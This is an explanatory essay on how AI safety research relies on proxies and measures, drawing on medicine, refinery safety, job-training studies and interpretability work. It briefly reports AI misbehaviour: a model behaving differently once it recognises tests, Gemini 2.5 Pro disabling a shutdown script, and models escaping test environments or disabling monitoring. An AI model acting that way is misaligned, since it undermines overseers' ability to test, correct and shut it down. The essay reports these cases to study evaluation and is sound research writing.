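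Disagreement also lets the person in charge pick the expert whose views are most convenient. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to advanced AI but needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another holds views that could be stretched to justify racing. The company adopts the second thinker's views, in a version that favors racing even more. The company head could be sincere, and the second thinker could be right, but the company's endorsement would not be evidence that those views are correct.

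MIRI's essay suggests separating two kinds of payment. A funder could credibly promise large rewards for work that later proves good, and separately make advance payments to people who seem likely to produce it. Yudkowsky has more hope for this than for hiring geniuses, though not much hope. Good work may well be easier to recognise after five years than in a proposal, but someone still has to recognise it, and the advance payments still depend on proxies.

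### No credit for restraint

Proxies mostly record what people did. A researcher who has an idea that would speed up dangerous capabilities and keeps quiet about it adds nothing to a paper count or a list of achievements.

Jan Kulveit described such a case in a reply to *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's essay on the leading AI companies. Early in 2023, Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed why language models were bad at acting on their own and what might fix it. The ideas included giving models space to write out their thinking and using harnesses, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The group thought these were easy ways to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and carried on with theoretical work on agents made up of other agents.

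Kulveit thinks the group might have grown, and made its members richer and more famous, if it had pursued those ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Its funding has improved since the start of 2026, but Kulveit doesn't think this changes the basic argument.

This is one group's account of its own good conduct, and nobody can check whether the ideas would have made it famous in 2023. That also makes it hard to give credit for such conduct, since, as one commenter pointed out, anyone can claim not to have done something.

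Another commenter proposed a technical fix in which researchers would publish a hash of an idea, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but can later prove that it existed. They would release the text once somebody else had published the idea. A researcher who had considered doing this replied that researchers would need to do a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, to prove they had a good version of an idea, which is hardly worthwhile if they don't intend to pursue it. A further suggestion was to count harmful work against the people who did it instead of trying to reward restraint. This would at least be based on work that was actually done, but people would still have to agree on what was harmful.

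Kulveit also argued that some people's integrity is more likely to be noticed than others'. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle, and then used the attention he got as a former OpenAI researcher to warn about the risks. Someone with even more foresight might never have joined, but would then have struggled to get noticed and certainly wouldn't appear in an essay as an example of integrity. Kulveit added that people pay attention to Ngo's own writing partly because Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

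This is also a selection effect. Someone who looks for trustworthy people among the prominent will find those who first did what it takes to become prominent, and may conclude that trustworthy people join leading companies. Ngo accepted part of this, but replied that unknown people can still win attention on LessWrong with good writing, and that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small.

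### Talking oneself out of the hard part

People sometimes turn to easy problems without a funder pushing them. Wentworth imagines a third newcomer, Carol, who is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, so that they never see the problem they were meant to fix. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve this without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees no way to begin, and within seconds her mind goes back to something easier. Wentworth calls this "flinching away".

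Carol justifies her work afterwards. She might add an assumption that makes the problem simpler and declare the problem impossible without it. She might say that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder version. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

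This resembles surrogation, but here the researcher avoids something unpleasant instead of confusing a measure with a goal. The evidence for it in AI safety is thin. Wentworth mentions a workshop on the puzzle game Baba Is You where people apparently behaved this way very reliably. When stuck on a level, they would assume something that made it easier and insist that the level was otherwise impossible. That makes the flinch believable, but it is little evidence of how many alignment researchers do it.

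Commenters on the post disagreed about whether researchers flinch from hard problems. One doubted it because researchers in the field win respect for discovering new difficulties. Another remembered people openly admitting, about five years earlier, that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work. These comments don't establish whether researchers who work on tractable problems are flinching from harder ones or have chosen them for good reasons.

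Wentworth's theory is also hard to test. Wentworth writes that a person who flinches will always find a justification, and will find another if someone refutes the first. A critic could therefore treat any defence of a research project as a sign of flinching. One reviewer dismissed this way of arguing as armchair psychology about one's opponents. A fairer check would be to ask researchers in advance what result would make them drop a project, then see whether they drop it if that result occurs.

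Ngo's confession is a better kind of evidence. Ngo had voted strongly against a post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies, and rediscovered this while writing *What just happened?*. Ngo attributes the vote to fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This is only one case, but Ngo had nothing obvious to gain from reporting it.

Motivated reasoning can also be visible in a set of arguments when it isn't visible in any one of them. Some safety researchers defended speeding up one ingredient of AI progress by arguing that another ingredient would limit the overall pace. Different people made this argument about algorithms, investment and public understanding. Any one of these arguments might be sound, but Ngo points out that they can't all be, because speeding up every ingredient eventually leaves none to limit the pace.

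Kulveit thinks that rewards change what people believe as well as what they say. In this view, people's beliefs shift until the well-paid option seems harmless or even helpful, and hardly anyone decides to do harm for money. Intelligence doesn't protect people from this, because clever people produce better justifications. Kulveit guesses that it would be better to change the rewards than to ask people to keep sacrificing themselves. Ngo is less interested in what most people can manage and hopes that a few leaders who resist such pressure will make resisting easier for others. Neither has evidence about which approach would work.

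### Organisations that look the part

An organisation can keep a weak proxy because outsiders expect it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that schools, hospitals and companies survive partly by having the departments, procedures and qualifications that society considers proper. They call these expectations myths, because people take them for granted whether or not they help with the work. For example, a company can reassure investors with an economic analysis of its plan, even if nobody reads it. If the plan fails, managers can cite the analysis to show they were careful.

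The accepted forms often get in the way of practical work, so organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff sort out the real work informally, and the organisation describes its goals in terms that are easy to satisfy. A hospital's goal becomes treating patients instead of curing them, for example, and a school's becomes producing students instead of learning. Managers avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. Accrediting agencies and trustees go along with this by accepting credentials at face value and assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

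Meyer and Rowan include research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to appraise, which suggests that AI safety groups would behave this way too. A non-profit might publish papers regularly, appoint eminent advisers and report where its trainees found jobs because donors expect all three, while its researchers decide what to work on by quite different standards. The industry staff who told interviewers that they don't use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems may be describing something similar, although their internal tests may simply be better.

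The theory fits some cases less well. Meyer and Rowan expect such organisations to keep evaluation to a minimum, yet Anthropic let METR publish a review that found Anthropic's risk report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment. One case doesn't refute a general tendency, and a company under public pressure may gain legitimacy by submitting to a review. If so, reviews are among the things outsiders expect, and it is much harder to satisfy a demanding review for show than to publish more papers.

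Meyer and Rowan propose a theory but don't test it. They end by suggesting studies, such as one on whether banks would lend more to a company that attached economic projections to its plans. They take no position on whether decoupling is bad overall, since trust may encourage people to do their best and inspections may lower morale. A safety lab that publishes just enough to satisfy its donors, and otherwise lets its researchers follow their own judgement, might do better work than one that manages its staff by paper count. The weak proxy persists in the first kind of lab because it does little harm there.

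### Why nobody drops a proxy alone

Suppose ten research groups compete for five grants each year, and the funder chooses the groups with the most papers. Each group can write three quick papers or one careful one. Each has an even chance of a grant whether they all write quick papers or all write careful ones, but the research is better if they write careful ones. However, if only one group switches from quick papers to a careful one, it is certain to get no grant.

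An agreement among the ten groups to write careful papers would be fragile, because any group that went back to quick ones would be certain to win the money. Funding would still depend on paper counts even if every group despised them and could explain their faults.

Research on scientific methods describes a real version of this conflict. Smaldino and McElreath point out that high statistical power benefits a scientific field more than it benefits the individual scientist. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* reports a model by Higginson and Munafò in which research groups do best for themselves by mostly chasing new findings with small studies that have only 10 to 40 per cent power. Meyer and Rowan similarly claim that an organisation that departs from the accepted structure loses legitimacy, however efficient it may be. In AI safety itself, the evidence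 consists of stories like Kulveit's.

People with savings or a permanent job are freer to ignore a shared proxy. Ngo urges researchers to become more financially and socially independent of the field, but acknowledges having money and prestige from OpenAI and thinks this should make readers more sceptical of the advice.

Wentworth blames much of the streetlighting on recruitment through university effective altruism groups, whose members mostly lack the technical skill to see how to approach the hard problems. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc and letting them form a largely separate community. A reviewer objected that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people who train at MATS. The new community would also still have to decide which of its members were making progress. "Roughly a physics postdoc" is itself a proxy, and physicists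 who need grants would face the same choice between quick papers and careful ones.

A funder can break the deadlock more easily than the groups can, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to move first. In the example, it could ask each group for its single best paper and ignore the rest, so nobody would gain by writing three quick ones. It would then have to judge the papers, which brings back the problem of expertise. Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the money in AI safety that it could make a proxy nearly worthless by ignoring it, but if it chose a bad replacement, that mistake would spread just as widely.

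## What happened to proxies in medicine and industrial safety

Replacing a bad proxy helps only if the new one is better, and a funder of AI safety research has no obvious way to tell whether it is. Doctors and safety engineers also chose proxies because the outcomes they cared about were slow or rare, but they could sometimes check how good a proxy had been after patients had died or survived, or a refinery had exploded.

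### The heart drugs that worked on the proxy

After a heart attack, the heart can produce extra beats that start too early in its main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with such irregular rhythms have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart problems. The link was plausible because an extra beat can set off a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, so it seemed that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

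Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats well. The US Food and Drug Administration approved both drugs for patients with dangerous or severe irregular rhythms, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths. Maloney (1989) recalls in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that companies marketed them vigorously and that doctors also came to use them for benign extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two.

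The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was the first proper test of whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs helped patients. Researchers recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and felt few or no symptoms. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), patients first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine to see whether one of them suppressed the beats. This worked for 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to receive either the active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved on the proxy while taking a drug, which should have given the drugs an unusually good chance of success.

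In April 1989 the board that monitored the trial's safety looked at the interim results and found, to its surprise, that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on the matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count, after an average of ten months, was much the same:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
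| Deaths from irregular rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug. Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drug and perhaps one without it, and some heart attack survivors die anyway. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so they would not have alerted doctors either. Meanwhile, the heart monitor would have shown the treatment working.

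The proxy could also have led doctors to reject a good treatment. Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older type of heart drug, improved survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. Someone who ranked treatments by how many extra beats they suppressed might have put the harmful drugs above beta blockers.

A mistaken inference is only part of the explanation. Maloney writes that advertisements in medical journals played down the risk that the drugs would make heart rhythms worse. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Holman's argument that the case is mainly an example of massive bias from commercial sponsorship. Mistaken inference and sponsorship bias fit together as explanations, because a company that sells a drug has little reason to question a proxy on which the drug does well.

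Doctors may then have drawn too broad a lesson from the trial, which had shown that the proxy failed for particular drugs in particular patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review article, argues that doctors extended the results to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that flecainide harmed those patients.

### Why correlation is not enough

In the year the trial stopped, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate endpoint, the medical term for a proxy that replaces the true outcome in a trial. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice this comes down to two main criteria:

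λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

Here λ is the rate at which patients die at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and x is the treatment. The second criterion requires the surrogate to carry some information about the death rate, which is roughly what people mean by a correlation. The first is much harder to meet. Once we know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing their treatment must not improve our estimate of their risk of dying, so the surrogate has to capture all of the treatment's effect on survival.

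Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 per cent of untreated patients with many extra beats die within a year, compared with 1 per cent of those with few, so the second criterion holds. A drug then leaves every patient with few extra beats. If the first criterion also held, only 1 per cent of the treated patients would die. But suppose the drug kills another 7 per cent in some other way. Among patients with few extra beats, 8 per cent of those on the drug die, compared with 1 per cent of those not on it. The drug has doubled the death rate from 4 to 8 per cent while improving the surrogate, which still predicts death among untreated patients as well as before.

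This is causal Goodhart, and raising the proxy also did harm. Fleming and DeMets summarize the general point as "A correlate does not a surrogate make" and describe several ways a surrogate can fail. It may be a side effect of the disease with no influence on the outcome. The disease may kill by several routes, while the treatment blocks only the one the surrogate measures. The treatment may also help by a route the surrogate misses. They think the most important problem is that treatments have unanticipated effects unrelated to the disease.

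Even a correlation among treated patients can mislead. In the arrhythmia trial and its sequel, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were about 40 per cent less likely to die from an irregular rhythm or have a cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. This is probably because easily suppressed beats are a sign of a healthier heart, but anyone who compared only these two groups might have concluded that suppression was saving lives. The trial avoided this mistake because the patients on placebo had easily suppressed beats too.

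Prentice's definition also makes validity depend on the treatments under comparison. How much people smoke might be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking classes, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer in smokers. Whether cholesterol is a good proxy also depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of various treatments that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10 per cent. Deaths from heart disease fell by 9 per cent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and total deaths rose by 1 per cent. In a later trial, a newer drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent.

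The same goes for a safety benchmark. Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail tests showed that a given score can mean different things depending on how the model was trained, which the first criterion rules out, so validating a benchmark for one training method does not validate it for the next.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met the definition, partly because patients in a large trial had improved their blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that the criteria are also hard to verify, and that they match Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are yes-or-no events. Verification is hard partly because a researcher has to show that a treatment has no further effect, and a small study can easily miss one.

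But giving up surrogates altogether would make some trials much larger. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of a drug to prevent prostate cancer that might have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. Using biopsy results instead cut that number to about a third. They recommend using surrogates in early trials to decide which treatments deserve a large study, and measuring the true outcome in the final trial except in rare cases. AI safety researchers could use benchmarks in the same way to decide which methods deserve further study, but for the worst risks there is no final trial that could measure the true outcome.

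### Low injury rates at Texas City

BP's refinery at Texas City was the third largest in the United States. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting one of its units pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The instruments gave false readings, the tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosions killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180.

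Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) calls this rate a misleading indicator of how well the company was controlling the risk of a major accident.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, explained why. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and faulty alarms, which can lead to fires and explosions. BP had improved personal safety significantly, and it took the falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

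Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 98 from things like falls and two from leaks. If managers halve the first kind while leaks become twice as common, total injuries drop from 100 to 53 even though the danger of an explosion may have doubled.

Something like this seems to have happened at Texas City. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage the site. Staff completed 95 per cent of the tasks on their process safety list in 2002 but only 79 per cent in 2004. The site's process safety manager said that the completion rate had fallen since the company dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003, which is what Kerr or Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted.

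People at the refinery could see the danger, so ignorance was not the main problem. Consultants who surveyed the staff in late 2004 reported exceptional fear of a catastrophe and a feeling that managers worried too much about seat belts. They also found that managers paid more attention to individual injuries than to equipment, because injuries counted for or against them at the time, while neglected equipment might fail "on someone else's watch". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

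There is unusually direct evidence that the injury rate still affected BP's decisions. One of its vice-presidents told the Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates had improved. The regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates.

Other things contributed to the disaster, including deep budget cuts, worn equipment and operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP might not have spent more even if it had had better figures. Investigators chose this refinery because it exploded, so the case can't show how often a low injury rate goes with a high risk of explosion. But the Panel found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries, which makes it less likely that Texas City was a fluke.

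The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for better incident reporting and new indicators of safety. Leaks are a more sensible proxy for explosions than falls are, because a leak is often an early stage of the same kind of accident. But a count of leaks would be easy to corrupt. According to the same business plan, staff were already failing to report some incidents for fear of the consequences, and a bonus for fewer leaks could make that worse.

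An AI company could repeat BP's mistake even with accurate figures. Users benefit when its chatbot gives fewer offensive or unsafe answers to everyday requests, just as BP's workers benefited from having fewer falls. But that improvement is weak evidence about whether a model would sabotage its developers' work, because sabotage may have entirely different causes. The Panel also warned that time without a major accident does not necessarily mean all is well and may make people complacent, and the same applies to years without an AI catastrophe.

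### Safety work that does not make work safer

Organisations can keep doing things in the name of safety even when those things make nobody safer. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, call these activities "safety work" and contrast them with the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. For example, filling in a risk assessment form is safety work whether or not it prevents any injuries.

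Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance and only partly an attempt to reach a goal. The safety of work is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, so evidence that an organisation does safety work substitutes for evidence that its work is safe. Even when safety work prevents nothing, it continues because it meets other needs. It helps people inside the organisation make sense of safety when they are uncertain, and it convinces outsiders that the organisation is doing enough. Without convincing them, the organisation might not be able to carry on its main business.

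This resembles Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that adopt the forms society expects, but here an organisation may have to adopt them to stay open. A manager who scrapped a useless audit could lose a contract even if nobody became less safe, so it would be unfair to call a manager who keeps one foolish or dishonest.

SafetyRisk's *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, lists the four kinds of safety work in the paper: affirming that the organisation values safety, proving it to outsiders, setting rules, and physically changing the workplace. SafetyRisk rejects this division, arguing that safety is really about helping people deal with risk. Of the four, only physical changes to the workplace alter the hazard directly, and safety staff may do this kind of work least. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that the safety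 professionals they observed concentrated on the other three kinds and often could not state an objective for their tasks.

Much of what AI companies publish about safety is safety work, meaning that it is partly intended to convince regulators and customers. Risk reports and tables of benchmark scores are examples. They may also lead the company to find and fix a problem. A funder could ask for an example of something the company did differently because of a report. If there isn't one, the report is probably only safety work.

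### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Proxies can also work very well. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) studied a randomised experiment on a California programme that helped unemployed people train and look for work in the late 1980s. Researchers had nine years of follow-up data on the participants, and Athey and colleagues asked how soon someone could have predicted the nine-year effect.

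Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from the experiment and contains the early results for people who were offered the programme and people who were not. The other can come from ordinary records, as long as it contains both early results and the long-term outcome for the same people. The researchers use the second set to learn how early results predict the long-term outcome Y:

index = E[Y | S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ]

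Each S is an early result, such as the employment rate in one quarter. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated long-term effect. For example, suppose the records show that each extra percentage point of employment in the first year adds 0.2 points to the long-term rate, and each extra point in the second year adds 0.5. A programme that raises employment by 10 points in the first year and 4 in the second has an estimated long-term effect of 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 points.

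In Riverside, the county where the programme worked best, an index built from the first six quarters gave an estimate very close to the actual effect over nine years. Simply averaging the results to date would have taken 6.25 years to give a comparable estimate. Any single quarter was badly misleading on its own. The Riverside index also predicted the pattern of effects in three other counties, which had run different versions of the programme.

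The main assumption is surrogacy, which is Prentice's first criterion applied to the whole set of early results. Once we know a person's early results, also knowing whether they were in the programme must not help us predict their long-term outcome. This is more plausible with six measures than with one, because six are more likely to cover all the ways the programme could have an effect. The method also assumes that the two groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures, and that early results predict later ones in the same way in both datasets.

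If those assumptions hold, the index can give a more precise estimate of the programme's effect than the real outcome can. Using it reduced the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35 per cent compared with using the full nine years of employment data. The index is more precise because it leaves out later changes in people's employment that are unrelated to the programme.

Researchers can partly test surrogacy by predicting third-year outcomes from the first six quarters and checking the prediction against the actual results before they rely on a prediction for the ninth year. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have passed such checks in several studies.

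This success came in fairly easy conditions, because early employment is the same kind of thing as later employment. Athey and colleagues leave open whether a measure such as childhood test scores could predict adult earnings as well. A safety benchmark differs even more from a catastrophe than a test score does from earnings. More benchmarks would help only if they covered the routes to catastrophe that the first one missed, and those in use mostly cover known risks.

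### What AI safety researchers can check

How well people could check each proxy depended on how many similar cases they had, whether they eventually saw the outcome, and whether the treatment had been assigned at random.

| | Similar cases | Outcome seen | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs | About 1,500 patients | Deaths within months | Yes |
| Refinery safety | Many leaks, few explosions | Yes, after a disaster | No |
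| Job training | Participants in four counties | Employment over nine years | Yes |
| Everyday AI failures | Many runs of each model | Often, if someone checks | Possible |
| AI catastrophe | None | No | No |

For everyday failures, AI safety researchers are in some ways better off than doctors. They can compare copies of one model trained with and without a technique, and run each copy thousands of times, though all those runs are evidence about only one model. A company could test whether models that score well on an honesty benchmark make fewer false claims in ordinary use, and drop the benchmark if they don't. It would have to repeat the test for new models and training methods, because a link found in earlier models may not hold for later ones.

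The refinery case is the closest match for catastrophic risk from AI, since the worst outcome was rare and nobody could study it in a randomised trial. But BP had earlier explosions to learn from, and engineers understood how a leak becomes a fire. AI companies now have some precursors to count, such as models that break out of a test environment or disable their monitoring. Estimates of how often these would lead to something much worse are still guesses.

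Both of Prentice's criteria contain the rate of the true outcome, so nobody can test either one for a catastrophe that has never happened. The nearest substitute is to create smaller cases with a known answer, as in auditing games, where investigators look for a flaw that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

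## Attempts to build better measures for alignment research

Interpretability researchers have replaced their first set of proxies because those scores could improve without showing whether the research was useful. People who run auditing games hope to avoid that problem by studying models whose flaws they know. In 2026, AI agents did alignment research that was scored numerically, and they found weaknesses in the scoring that its designers had missed.

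### How sparse autoencoders got their scores

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to identify concepts from these numbers, but one number often seems to represent several things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons for all its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

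A sparse autoencoder is a second model that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a long dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern will match one concept, such as French text or a request for something harmful. In a common version, the rewritten activations and the quantity that training minimises are:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

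loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a constant, each d is a pattern, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most of the f's to zero. For example, suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first pattern and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or 5 of the third alone, for a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, so training favors the third pattern alone because its penalty is lower.

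Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against. Reconstruction error and sparsity (how few patterns the autoencoder uses) were the obvious scores because anyone could calculate them for any model. A new design that lowered the error without using more patterns looked like clear progress. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reported such an improvement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals.

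Early signs suggested that the scores overstated how well the method worked. One way to test an autoencoder is to replace a model's activations with its reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

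Researchers often reported the same damage as a percentage of "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations. If a model's prediction loss is 1.5, and rises to 2.0 with the reconstruction and to 11.5 with the activations deleted, the loss recovered is (11.5 − 2.0) / (11.5 − 1.5), or 95 per cent. The rise from 1.5 to 2.0 could undo most of the model's training, even though 95 per cent sounds nearly perfect. Leo Gao agreed that the comparison gave misleadingly big numbers, and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that people didn't know how to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

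### Trying them on a practical task

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests, including ones hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with some simpler task.

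Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. They compared it with probes that could use only a few of the autoencoder's patterns. They expected these to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with fewer inputs is less likely to learn accidental features of its training data. They trained both kinds on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

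The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single pattern from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 patterns, a probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information necessary for the task.

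The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, which had helped the team notice formatting quirks, such as final brackets, that gave away which prompts were harmful. The team removed these quirks before the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and done worse on new prompts.

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. They based the decision on more than this one task. Other groups had found similar results for making models forget things and for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The few clear successes mostly came from rather artificial settings.

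*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. This looks more like what John and colleagues call open failure than like Goodhart's law, because there is little sign that the scores tracked usefulness until researchers began optimizing for them. More probably, nobody had checked whether the scores tracked usefulness, so a rule against optimizing for them would not have helped.

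### Proxy tasks with a stated purpose

In December 2025 the DeepMind team, which had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers now name a larger goal, which they call a North Star, and choose a "proxy task" they can measure on today's models. For example, the larger goal might be to find evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers, and the proxy task might be to extract a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

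A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the larger goal. Reconstruction error failed this test because the team couldn't say what a lower error would allow anyone to do.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic subtracted a pattern in the activations linked to this recognition, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 per cent. Interpretability had produced a clearly useful result with simple steering, which sparse autoencoders did not beat.

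The 8 per cent figure is itself a proxy and could be wrong. The subtracted pattern might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt this, but say researchers need to check.

They also expect proxy tasks to track the larger goal less well if people optimise for them too hard. For example, a lie detector might get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss every model that deceives strategically without writing anything like that. They recommend regularly asking how scores on a task could improve without progress towards the larger goal, trying the method on different data, and replacing the task when it stops being informative.

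Another of the team's rules is to try the easiest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Had the team started with a complicated method, they might have reached the same answer and credited the method, even though reading the reasoning was enough.

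### Does measurement crowd out understanding?

Subtracting a pattern can change a model's behaviour without showing why the model behaved that way. If careers depend on proxy tasks, researchers may get good at such interventions and stop looking for explanations. Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can be to make a correct prediction. For example, a researcher who thinks a model is confused can predict that clearer instructions will change its behaviour, then test that. Tasks like this protect work on explanations that already yield predictions, but they do less for an idea that will take two more years to yield any.

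Richard Ngo argued in a comment that hardly anyone could have said in advance how the most important discoveries would be useful. Ngo's example was Newton, who could not have planned mechanics around its applications, least of all those within ten years. Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and that not everyone thinks survival depends on understanding intelligence from first principles. Ngo later clarified that much of the criticism was aimed at other parts of AI safety.

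Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much undirected research there should be, but they agree that part of the field should do it. They think an additional researcher should favour work whose progress can be measured, because researchers already drift towards what they find beautiful, though they admit it is hard to tell whether this drift exists. As a compromise, they suggest following curiosity for a fixed period, often two weeks, then trying to show that the findings help with some task. Researchers who can't show this may extend the period once.

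Lindsey's own team works differently. Nanda and colleagues say that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. They consider the team unusually successful at exploratory work, which is some evidence against requiring a score from the start.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to practical work too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic science of how models think and generalise.

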